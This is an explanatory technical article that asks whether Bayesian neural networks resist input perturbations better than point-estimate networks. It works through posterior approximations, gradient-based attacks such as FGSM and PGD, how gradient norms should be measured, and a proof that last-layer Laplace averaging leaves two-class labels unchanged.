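# Whether Bayesian neural networks are more robust to input perturbations than point-estimate networks

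## Point estimates, posteriors and perturbed inputs

A neural network classifier uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as an image, into a probability for each of several classes. Ordinary training finds one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions of the networks that this distribution covers. Researchers developed Bayesian neural networks largely to get better estimates of uncertainty. Separate work on adversarial examples showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Together, these lines of work raise the question of whether averaging over weights also makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input.

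### One digit classifier

In *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to tell 0s, 6s and 8s apart. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the input $x$ is a list of 784 brightness values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. In their other MNIST tests, they used hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. A three-class network of that shape has 108,931 weights, including each layer's constant terms. We write $\theta$ for the list of all these weights.

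For each class $k$ the network computes a score, the logit $f_k(x;\theta)$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x,\theta)=\frac{e^{f_k(x;\theta)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x;\theta)}}$$

The loss on one image is $L(x,y;\theta)=-\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$, which is large when the correct label $y$ has a low probability. Training looks for weights that make the total small, commonly with an added penalty on large weights known as weight decay:

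$$J(\theta)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}L(x_n,y_n;\theta)+\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

This formula has a Bayesian reading, which Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, set out. The sum is minus the log-likelihood of the training data $D$. The penalty is, up to a constant, minus the log of a prior under which every weight follows a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\gamma^2$. Minimising $J$ therefore finds the most probable weights given the data and the prior, the maximum a posteriori or MAP weights:

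$$\theta_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_\theta\,\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)\big]$$

A MAP network predicts using only $p(y\mid x,\theta_{\text{MAP}})$. Training without the prior term seeks the maximum-likelihood weights instead. Both methods give point-estimate networks, but they are different baselines. If a Bayesian network is more robust than a MAP network with the same prior, the natural explanation is that it averages over weights. But if the baseline was trained by gradient descent with no stated prior, the Bayesian network's prior may explain the difference, since a prior that favours small weights tends to make the output less sensitive to the input even without averaging.

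The posterior is the distribution whose peak is $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Up to a constant factor the numerator is $e^{-J(\theta)}$. Two weight settings with the same value of $J$ thus have the same posterior density, however differently they classify images unlike any in the training set. The averaged prediction takes all of them into account, in practice through $S$ weight samples $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$ from the posterior:

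$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s)$$

The prediction is the average of the sampled networks' probabilities, not of their weights or logits. Suppose three sampled networks give a smudged digit probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.10 of being a 6. The averaged prediction is 0.66, pulled down by the third network's low probability. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) describe standard training as the limiting case in which a single spike at the mode replaces the whole posterior.

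### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a network with a hundred thousand weights. Every experiment on a Bayesian neural network therefore tests an approximation, and the approximations differ a good deal.

The Laplace approximation starts from a finished MAP network. It places a Gaussian around the MAP weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the loss curvature there:

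$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\big(\nabla^2_\theta J(\theta_{\text{MAP}})\big)^{-1}$$

The Laplace approximation gives weights less spread in directions where the loss rises more steeply. The last-layer version does this only for the final layer and fixes the other weights at their MAP values. In a digit network of the size above, 195 of the 108,931 weights are then uncertain. Li and colleagues' Bayesian digit classifier uses this version, so its earlier layers respond to a pixel exactly as the MAP network's do.

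Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions $q$ and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, gave each weight its own independent Gaussian, which doubles the number of parameters, and minimised

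$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big]-\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]$$

The first term keeps $q$ close to the prior, and the second favors a good fit to the data. Independent Gaussians cannot represent correlated weights or a posterior with several peaks.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training this way amounts to a form of variational inference. To make a prediction, one keeps dropout on, runs the same image through the network $T$ times and averages the outputs.

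Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. It simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior density and uses the positions the particle visits as weight samples. HMC is considered the gold standard because it yields samples from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. However, it requires an extreme amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors and needed up to tens of thousands of passes through the training data for one sample.

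Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They trained several networks (five by default) on the same data from different random starting weights and averaged their probabilities equally. Others have since given the method a Bayesian reading, and Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of standard variational inference were. Still, as *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) points out, neither deep ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout would recover the true posterior even in an infinite limit. This makes an ensemble a useful control, because if it does as well as a Bayesian network, the benefit may come from averaging and not require an accurate posterior.

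### Perturbations, norms and robust accuracy

A perturbation is a change $\delta$ added to an input, giving $x+\delta$. Its size depends on the norm. The two in common use are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation size allowed, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure size. On a 784-pixel image, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 lets every pixel shift by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The $\ell_2$ length of such a change is at most $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$. An $\ell_2$ radius of 2.8 therefore allows any such change, but it also allows seven pixels to turn from fully black to fully white. Both norms are in current use. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) defines its attacks under $\ell_\infty$, while *A unified Bayesian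 framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests Bayesian networks on MNIST under $\ell_2$.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after a given perturbation. Three kinds of perturbation matter here, and a classifier can be robust to one but not another.

Random noise changes each pixel without regard to the image or the classifier. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, study it as a separate problem. Their measure suggests an upper bound on a network's mean squared error for a given amount of input perturbation. Because the noise is random, the bound holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

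Natural corruption covers the ways in which real images go bad. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a benchmark from 15 types, among them motion blur, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions $c$ that a classifier is likely to meet:

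$$\mathbb E_{c}\big[P(\hat y(c(x))=y)\big]$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted label. No norm appears in it, and fog can alter every pixel by a large amount. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 types, so this category overlaps with random noise. The reason to keep them apart is that plain pixel noise favours no direction, whereas blur and fog change images in structured patterns.

Worst-case change is the work of an adversary who knows the classifier and picks the most damaging $\delta$ within the radius. Robust accuracy then becomes

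$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x_n+\delta)=y_n\big]$$

so that an image counts as correct only if no allowed change breaks it. An attack merely searches for such a change and may miss it. The figure that an attack yields is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a worst-case perturbation can change even a linear score $w^\top x$ far more than random noise of the same per-pixel size. Suppose each of the $n$ weights has magnitude $m$. An adversary who shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon mn$. If the signs of the shifts are random instead, their effects mostly cancel, and the change in score has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon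 m\sqrt n$. With 784 pixels, the adversary's change is 28 times this standard deviation.

### FGSM and PGD on a single network

Finding the worst $\delta$ for a deep network is a hard optimisation problem, so attacks follow the input gradient of the loss, $\nabla_xL$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel changes. For small changes, $L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta^\top\nabla_xL$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit each pixel can move independently, and the right-hand side is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

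$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(x,y;\theta)\big)$$

This single step is the exact worst case for two-class logistic regression, but for a deep network it is only as good as the linear approximation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the step was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

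Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(x^{(t)},y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is a projection that returns the result to the allowed region. Under $\ell_\infty$ it clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Since the loss has many local maxima around an image, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from many random points in the region. An $\ell_2$ version usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks $\delta$ whenever it grows longer than $\varepsilon$.

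Both methods need a useful gradient, so an attack may fail because it lacks one rather than because the network is robust. Averaged predictions add a further complication, because an attacker has more than one gradient to choose from.

### Why researchers expected averaging to help

The expectation that Bayesian neural networks would be more robust came from how the two kinds of network behave far from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani sketched a point-estimate network whose logit keeps growing beyond the last training example, so the softmax gives a probability close to 1 where the network has no evidence. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, described how networks sampled from a posterior behave there. These networks all fit the training images, since otherwise they would have little posterior weight. Away from those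 images nothing constrains them, so their outputs are more or less arbitrary, and averaging their softmax probabilities gives a prediction close to uniform. If adversarial images lie away from the data, the averaged prediction should lose confidence on them.

Gal and Smith proved this for an idealised model that meets two conditions. It must have the same invariances as the data (if a shifted 6 is still a 6, the output must not change under the shift), and it must give low confidence on every input far from all valid ones. This low confidence reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not resolve.

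Carbone and colleagues give a second, more local reason. Gradient attacks search for directions in which the loss varies strongly, and this variability can intuitively be linked to uncertainty in the prediction. If the sampled networks' gradients point in conflicting directions, averaging might cancel them out.

Both arguments require the sampled networks to disagree within a small radius of a real image, along whichever direction the attacker picks. This condition is demanding, and early evidence gave reason to doubt that it holds. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that one adversarial image often fools networks with different architectures or networks trained on different subsets of the data. When sampled networks share a weakness in this way, their average has it too.

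The claim that Bayesian networks are more robust can mean three things. It can mean that the averaged prediction has smaller input gradients, so its output changes less per unit of change in a pixel. It can mean that the network has higher robust accuracy at a stated radius and norm. Or it can mean that the network gives better warning of altered inputs, through higher uncertainty on them than on clean ones, so that a user could set them aside even when the predicted label is wrong. Smaller gradients don't necessarily bring higher robust accuracy. For example, dividing every logit by ten makes the logits' input gradients ten times smaller but changes none of the predicted labels, so robust accuracy stays the same.

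## Which gradient is measured

Dividing every logit by ten shrinks the logits' input gradients, but it can make the input gradient of the loss much larger. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the division lowers that probability to 0.67 and makes the loss gradient about 33 times as large. The claim that Bayesian networks have smaller gradients than point-estimate networks can therefore be true for the logits and false for the loss. For a Bayesian network, researchers must also choose whether to average over the sampled weights before or after taking the gradient.

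### Gradients of a logit, a probability and the loss

Write $p_k$ for the probability that a single network gives to class $k$, and $y$ for the correct class. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, applied the chain rule to the softmax to show how the gradients relate:

$$\nabla_x p_k=p_k\Big(\nabla_x f_k-\sum_j p_j\nabla_x f_j\Big),\qquad \nabla_x L=-\frac{\nabla_x p_y}{p_y}=\sum_j p_j\nabla_x f_j-\nabla_x f_y$$

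The logit gradient $\nabla_x f_k$ covers only one class, while the predicted label depends on how that class compares with the others. If brightening a pixel raises every logit by the same amount, each logit gradient may be large there, but the probabilities don't change. More generally, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits changes every logit gradient by $\nabla_x g$ but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas deliberately altered an image classifier in this way. Its predictions did not change, but Grad-CAM, a method that builds heat maps from gradients inside the network, highlighted the wrong place instead of a soccer ball. They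 point out that two ordinary training runs could also end with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients. The gradient of a difference between two logits avoids the problem because $g$ cancels.

Probability gradients avoid it too, but they shrink wherever the softmax output is close to 0 or 1. With two classes, the probability gradient is the gradient of the logit difference $f_y-f_c$ multiplied by $p_y(1-p_y)$, where $c$ is the wrong class. The loss gradient is the same logit-difference gradient multiplied by $-(1-p_y)$. If the logit difference changes at a rate of 1 as a pixel brightens, the two gradients have the following sizes.

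| Probability of the correct class | Size of probability gradient | Size of loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

A probability gradient near zero can mean that the network is confidently right or wrong. The loss gradient distinguishes these cases, but it requires the correct label, and a few badly misclassified images can dominate its average over a test set. It also doesn't show which classes gain the probability that the correct class loses. If a three-class network gives the correct digit 0.4, its prediction is right when the other two digits have 0.3 each, but wrong when one of them has 0.6.

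A difference in confidence can make a Bayesian network look more sensitive than a point-estimate network when sensitivity is measured by the loss gradient. A Bayesian network averages the predictions of sampled networks, and where these disagree, the average is less extreme than the most confident of them. Suppose the Bayesian network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the point-estimate network gives it 0.999, and the log-odds of both respond equally to each pixel. The Bayesian network's loss gradient is then a hundred times as large, entirely because it is less confident.

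### The first-order bound

The linear approximation behind FGSM also shows how much damage a small perturbation can do. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ the worst case is the FGSM step itself, in which each pixel $i$ adds $\varepsilon\,|\partial L/\partial x_i|$ to the loss. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the largest value, which occurs when $\delta$ points along the gradient. So to first order

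$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big|\approx\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_1,\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big|\approx\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved the general version. For an attack limited in the $\ell_p$ norm, the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of its gradient, which is the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p+1/q=1$.

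If an image has 784 pixels and the loss gradient is 0.01 at every pixel, a perturbation with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 can add at most 0.001 to the loss through each pixel, but $784\times0.01\times0.1=0.784$ through all of them together. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation for a linear score. A rise of 0.784 in the loss multiplies the probability of the correct class by $e^{-0.784}=0.46$, so a probability of 0.9 would fall to 0.41.

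The choice of norm can change which of two networks is more sensitive. This network can be compared with one whose loss gradient is 0.5 at a single pixel and zero elsewhere. Under an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, the first network's loss can rise by 0.784 and the second's by 0.05. Under an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, the first network's loss can rise by 0.028 and the second's by 0.05. A heat map of the two gradients would make the second network look more sensitive regardless of which norm constrained the attacker.

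The formula bounds only the linear part of the change, which can be tiny near saturation. In the earlier two-class network, the probability of 0.999 corresponds to a logit difference of 6.91. If that difference has a gradient of 0.1 at each of the 784 pixels, the loss gradient is 0.0001 per pixel, and the first-order estimate of the rise in loss for a radius of 0.1 is 0.008. But if the logits are linear in the pixels, the attack lowers the logit difference by 7.84, to −0.93. The probability of the correct class drops to 0.28, the label flips and the loss rises by 1.26, about 160 times the estimate.

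The logit difference divided by the dual norm of its gradient is a better guide to the label. Here the ratio is $6.91/78.4=0.088$, which is approximately the $\ell_\infty$ radius at which the label changes if the logits are close to linear over that distance. Rescaling the logits or adding the same function to all of them does not change the ratio. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) uses the $\ell_2$ version of this distance.

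The accuracy of the linear estimate depends on the radius. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, with several kinds and strengths of regularisation. They attacked the networks with PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5% of the pixel range. Across all training methods, the share of images whose label the attack could change was nearly a single function of the average norm of the loss gradient. This is good evidence for the first-order account at small radii. MNIST tests commonly use a radius of 0.3, or 30% of the pixel range, which is sixty times as large.

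The gradient can change a lot even over a short distance, though. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) measured the gradient of a class score along a line from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

### Two loss gradients for a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network that predicts with $S$ weight samples has $S$ loss gradients, one per sample. The simplest summary is their mean:

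$$\bar g=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S\nabla_xL(x,y;\theta_s)$$

Carbone and colleagues used this mean in their theory and experiments. It is the gradient of the samples' average loss. The deployed network, however, averages probabilities and only then incurs a loss. With $p^{(s)}$ for the probability that sample $s$ gives to the correct class, that loss is

$$L_{\text{avg}}=-\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S p^{(s)}\Big)$$

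Differentiating gives $-\sum_s\nabla_xp^{(s)}\big/\sum_jp^{(j)}$. For each sample, $\nabla_xp^{(s)}=-p^{(s)}\nabla_xL(x,y;\theta_s)$, and substituting this in gives

$$\nabla_xL_{\text{avg}}=\sum_{s=1}^S\frac{p^{(s)}}{\sum_jp^{(j)}}\,\nabla_xL(x,y;\theta_s)$$

Each sample now counts in proportion to the probability it gives to the correct class. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, derived the same gradient for the whole posterior, as a ratio of two expectations. They noted that estimating both expectations from a finite sample gives a biased result, and constructed an unbiased estimator. For a network that always predicts with the same $S$ samples, the sum above is exact.

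The mean of the samples' loss gradients can be zero even when the averaged prediction is sensitive to the input. Suppose one of two sampled networks gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and has a loss gradient of +1 with respect to a pixel's brightness, while the other gives it 0.1 and has a gradient of −1. The mean gradient is 0, but the loss gradient of the averaged prediction is $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8$. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 lowers the averaged probability from 0.50 to about 0.46.

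The discrepancy can also go the other way. Suppose there are two classes and the two samples' logit differences have gradients of 10 and −10. The confident sample then has a loss gradient of $0.1\times10=1$ and the mistaken one a gradient of $0.9\times(-10)=-9$. The mean of these loss gradients is −4, but their weighted sum is $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-9)=0$, so the samples' effects cancel in the averaged prediction.

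On a clean digit that every sample classifies with near certainty, the weights are almost equal and the two gradients nearly coincide. They differ once a perturbation makes some samples misclassify the digit. Those samples give the correct class a low probability, so they have little weight in $\nabla_xL_{\text{avg}}$, which then depends mostly on the samples that still support the correct label. In $\bar g$ the misclassifying samples tend to dominate, because their loss gradients are the largest. This is one reason to expect a weaker attack from $\bar g$, and Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction instead.

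The order of operations makes no difference for a loss that is linear in the averaged output. Däubener and Fischer give the example of the margin loss for a fixed wrong class, which is that class's averaged output minus the correct class's.

Averaging the samples' logit gradients is even less informative. By Srinivas and Fleuret's argument, each sampled network can have its own function $g_s(x)$ added to all its logits without changing its predictions. If the gradients of these functions point in different directions, they cancel in the average, and the averaged logit gradient shrinks for a reason unrelated to the predictions.

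### Sampling error in gradient norms

An averaged gradient tends to get shorter as one adds samples, for reasons that need have nothing to do with robustness. Let $g_s$ be one sample's gradient, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over the posterior. If the samples are independent, their deviations from $\mu$ partly cancel, and the average of $S$ of them has covariance $\Sigma/S$. Its expected squared length is

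$$\mathbb E\,\Big\lVert\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^Sg_s\Big\rVert_2^2=\lVert\mu\rVert_2^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{S}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances of all the pixels' gradients. The algebra is familiar from training, where one averages weight gradients over a batch of examples. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) uses the same decomposition, and *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) likewise has the variance falling in inverse proportion to the batch size. If $\mu$ is zero, 100 samples give a typical length one tenth that of a single sample. If it isn't, the length levels off at $\lVert\mu\rVert_2$. Successive HMC samples are usually correlated, which slows the fall.

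Measurements by Däubener and Fischer show how misleading the length can be. They trained two networks of the same shape on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of clothing. One was a Bayesian network fitted by variational inference. The other, an "infinite mixture", also had a distribution over its weights but learned it by maximum likelihood. The mean gradient of the probability of the correct class had a length of 0.52 in the Bayesian network and 0.50 in the mixture. The average standard deviation per pixel was 0.032 in the Bayesian network and 0.096 in the mixture. Putting these averages into the formula gives the approximate lengths below. Däubener and Fischer measured the robust accuracies below with a one-step attack that had an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5 and used 100 samples.

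| Samples per prediction | Bayesian: gradient length | Bayesian: robust accuracy | Mixture: gradient length | Mixture: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 35.8% | 2.73 | 44.7% |
| 10 | 0.59 | 36.3% | 0.99 | 47.2% |
| 100 | 0.53 | 36.5% | 0.57 | 48.0% |

The Bayesian network's gradient halves in length, but its robust accuracy hardly changes. The mixture's gradient shrinks almost fivefold, and its robust accuracy rises by about three points. With one sample per prediction, the network with the much longer gradient is the more robust of the two.

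Both networks draw new weights for every prediction, so the attacker computes $\delta$ from one set of samples and the network classifies the perturbed input with another. To first order, $\delta$ changes the output by the inner product of $\delta$ and the second set's average gradient. The expected value of that product is $\delta^\top\mu$, however many samples the second set contains. Däubener and Fischer found that with more samples per prediction, the gradient became shorter but aligned better with the attack, so the product stayed about the same.

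A network may instead keep one fixed set of 100 samples. The gradient of their averaged prediction is then a property of the deployed predictor, and if it is smaller than that of a typical single sample, averaging has reduced the local slope. But a single posterior sample is not a MAP network, so this comparison does not show that the average has a smaller gradient than a MAP network. In the last-layer Laplace approximation, for example, the Gaussian is centred on the MAP weights and the logits are linear in the last-layer weights, so the mean logit gradient over the posterior is exactly the MAP network's. Adding samples shrinks the averaged gradient towards the MAP value, and a plot of this decline would look like growing robustness even though the MAP network had the smaller gradient from the start.

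The same caution applies to Carbone and colleagues' plots for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They computed $\bar g$ for 1,000 test images and found that its components were far from zero with a single sample but close to zero with 100. This is consistent with their theory that the posterior mean of the loss gradient vanishes, but also with a small nonzero mean plus sampling noise. They note that even a tiny average can have a meaningful sign, and FGSM uses only the sign. Saturation is a further complication, because Feng and colleagues found that very large logits in these networks had produced gradients of exactly zero for many samples.

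To separate the mean gradient $\mu$ from the noise, one can split the posterior samples into two independent halves, average the gradients within each half and take the inner product of the two averages. This inner product has expected value $\lVert\mu\rVert_2^2$, with no noise term.

### What a fair comparison fixes

The architecture and the image size should be the same for both networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in common networks with random initial weights, the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient grows with the square root of the number of pixels. They saw the same growth after ordinary training when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side. Carbone and colleagues report that $\bar g$ approached zero faster under HMC than under variational inference. However, their HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and their variational network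 had three of 512, so the inference method may not account for the whole difference.

The Bayesian network and the baseline should also have the same prior, so a MAP network is the right baseline for isolating the effect of averaging. Comparison with a baseline that has no stated prior can show only whether switching to a Bayesian network helps in practice.

The two networks need matching accuracy because a network that gives every image the same prediction has an input gradient of zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the last few points of test accuracy came with a considerable increase in gradients. In their experiments, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images during training, so both networks' gradients should be measured on the same held-out images. Feng and colleagues come close to a matched design. They gave their Bayesian and deterministic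 networks the same architectures, and on MNIST the HMC network had a clean accuracy of 99.26%, compared with 99.34% for its deterministic counterpart.

The output, norm and radius should also be the same for both kinds of network. Carbone and colleagues compared accuracy with robustness across more than 1,000 architectures and measured robustness by how far an attack moved the softmax probabilities. That measure depends on the network's confidence as well as on how far an input must move before the predicted label changes. They also chose different attack strengths for networks trained by HMC, variational inference and gradient descent. Their plots can therefore show how robustness varies with accuracy within each method, but not which method is the most robust.

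A comparison should state how many samples were used for the gradient and how many for the prediction. Feng and colleagues used 10 for each attack step and 100 for each prediction. A gradient norm computed from a few posterior samples puts the Bayesian network at a disadvantage, because it includes sampling noise that a point-estimate network doesn't have. More samples would remove this disadvantage. Averaging shrinks a deep ensemble's gradient in the same way, so an ensemble used as a control should have as many members as the Bayesian network has samples.

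## How a Gaussian posterior on the last layer changes sensitivity

For a two-class network with a Gaussian posterior on only its last layer, one can calculate how averaging over the posterior changes each gradient. In this case, the gradients can change severalfold while robust accuracy stays exactly the same.

### The distribution of the logit

Let $\phi(x)$ be the outputs of the last hidden layer, with a constant 1 added so that the bias counts as a weight. These outputs are the same for every posterior sample. With two classes a single weight vector $w$ is enough, and the logit $a=w^\top\phi(x)$ stands for the difference between the two class scores. The posterior over $w$ is Gaussian with mean $w_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $a$ is linear in $w$, so $a$ is Gaussian too:

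$$a\sim\mathcal N\big(m(x),v(x)\big),\qquad m(x)=w_{\text{MAP}}^\top\phi(x),\qquad v(x)=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

The mean $m(x)$ is the MAP network's own logit. The variance depends on how tightly the prior and the training images constrain the weights:

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{\gamma^2}I+\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top$$

Here $p_n$ is the MAP network's probability for one of the two classes on training image $n$. An image with $p_n=0.999$ has a factor of only 0.001 in this sum. A very confident network can therefore have a wide posterior, because 10,000 such images constrain the weights about as much as 40 images with the same features and $p_n=0.5$.

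The effect on the gradients also depends on the prior variance $\gamma^2$. In principle, the weight decay used in training determines this variance, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig note in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) that people often tune it separately afterwards. They proved that in a two-class network, a larger prior variance lowers the averaged prediction's confidence, and that the confidence returns to the MAP value as the variance goes to zero. Tuning the variance separately means that the Bayesian and MAP networks no longer have quite the same prior, and that the user partly chooses the size of any change in the gradients.

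### The probit approximation

The averaged prediction is the integral of the logistic function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ over this Gaussian, which has no closed form. MacKay (1992) proposed a simple approximation in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, calling it a "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs. Kristiadi and colleagues used this approximation in their analysis, as did Li and colleagues in the digit experiment.

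The first step replaces the logistic function with $\Phi(\lambda a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Both curves rise from 0 to 1 and pass through one half at $a=0$. Their slopes there are $1/4$ and $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which are equal if $\lambda^2=\pi/8$.

The integral of $\Phi(\lambda a)$ does have a closed form. If $\epsilon$ is a standard Gaussian variable independent of $a$, then $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that $\epsilon<\lambda a$. Its average over $a$ is the probability that $\epsilon-\lambda a$ is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean $-\lambda m$ and variance $1+\lambda^2v$, so

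$$\int\Phi(\lambda a)\,\mathcal N(a;m,v)\,da=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2v}}\right)$$

Changing $\Phi$ back to the logistic function gives the probit approximation:

$$p(y=1\mid x,D)\approx\sigma\big(\kappa(x)\,m(x)\big),\qquad\kappa(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi v(x)/8}}$$

Averaging over the posterior multiplies the MAP logit $m$ by a factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. We call $z=\kappa m$ the effective logit. A larger $v(x)$ moves the predicted probability towards 0.5 (*Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, 2020).

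For $m=4$ and $v=10$, $\kappa$ is 0.45 and $z$ is 1.80. The approximate averaged probability is 0.858, compared with 0.982 for the MAP network. Numerical integration gives 0.865, so the approximation is good enough here.

### The unchanged two-class boundary

Since $\kappa$ is positive, $\kappa m$ has the same sign as $m$. Kristiadi and colleagues used this to prove that the approximate prediction equals one half exactly where the MAP prediction does. A symmetry argument gives the same result for the exact integral. The function $\sigma(a)-\tfrac12$ takes opposite values at $a$ and $-a$. If $m=0$, the Gaussian is symmetric about zero, so these values cancel and the average of $\sigma(a)$ is one half. Raising $m$ while keeping $v$ fixed shifts the whole distribution upwards, which raises the average, and lowering $m$ lowers it. So whatever the variance at $x$, the averaged prediction is above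 one half when $m(x)>0$ and below it when $m(x)<0$.

The two networks therefore give every input the same label, including every perturbed input $x+\delta$, so their robust accuracies are equal at every radius and in every norm. Any difference found in an experiment must come from the attack or from the way the Bayesian prediction was computed.

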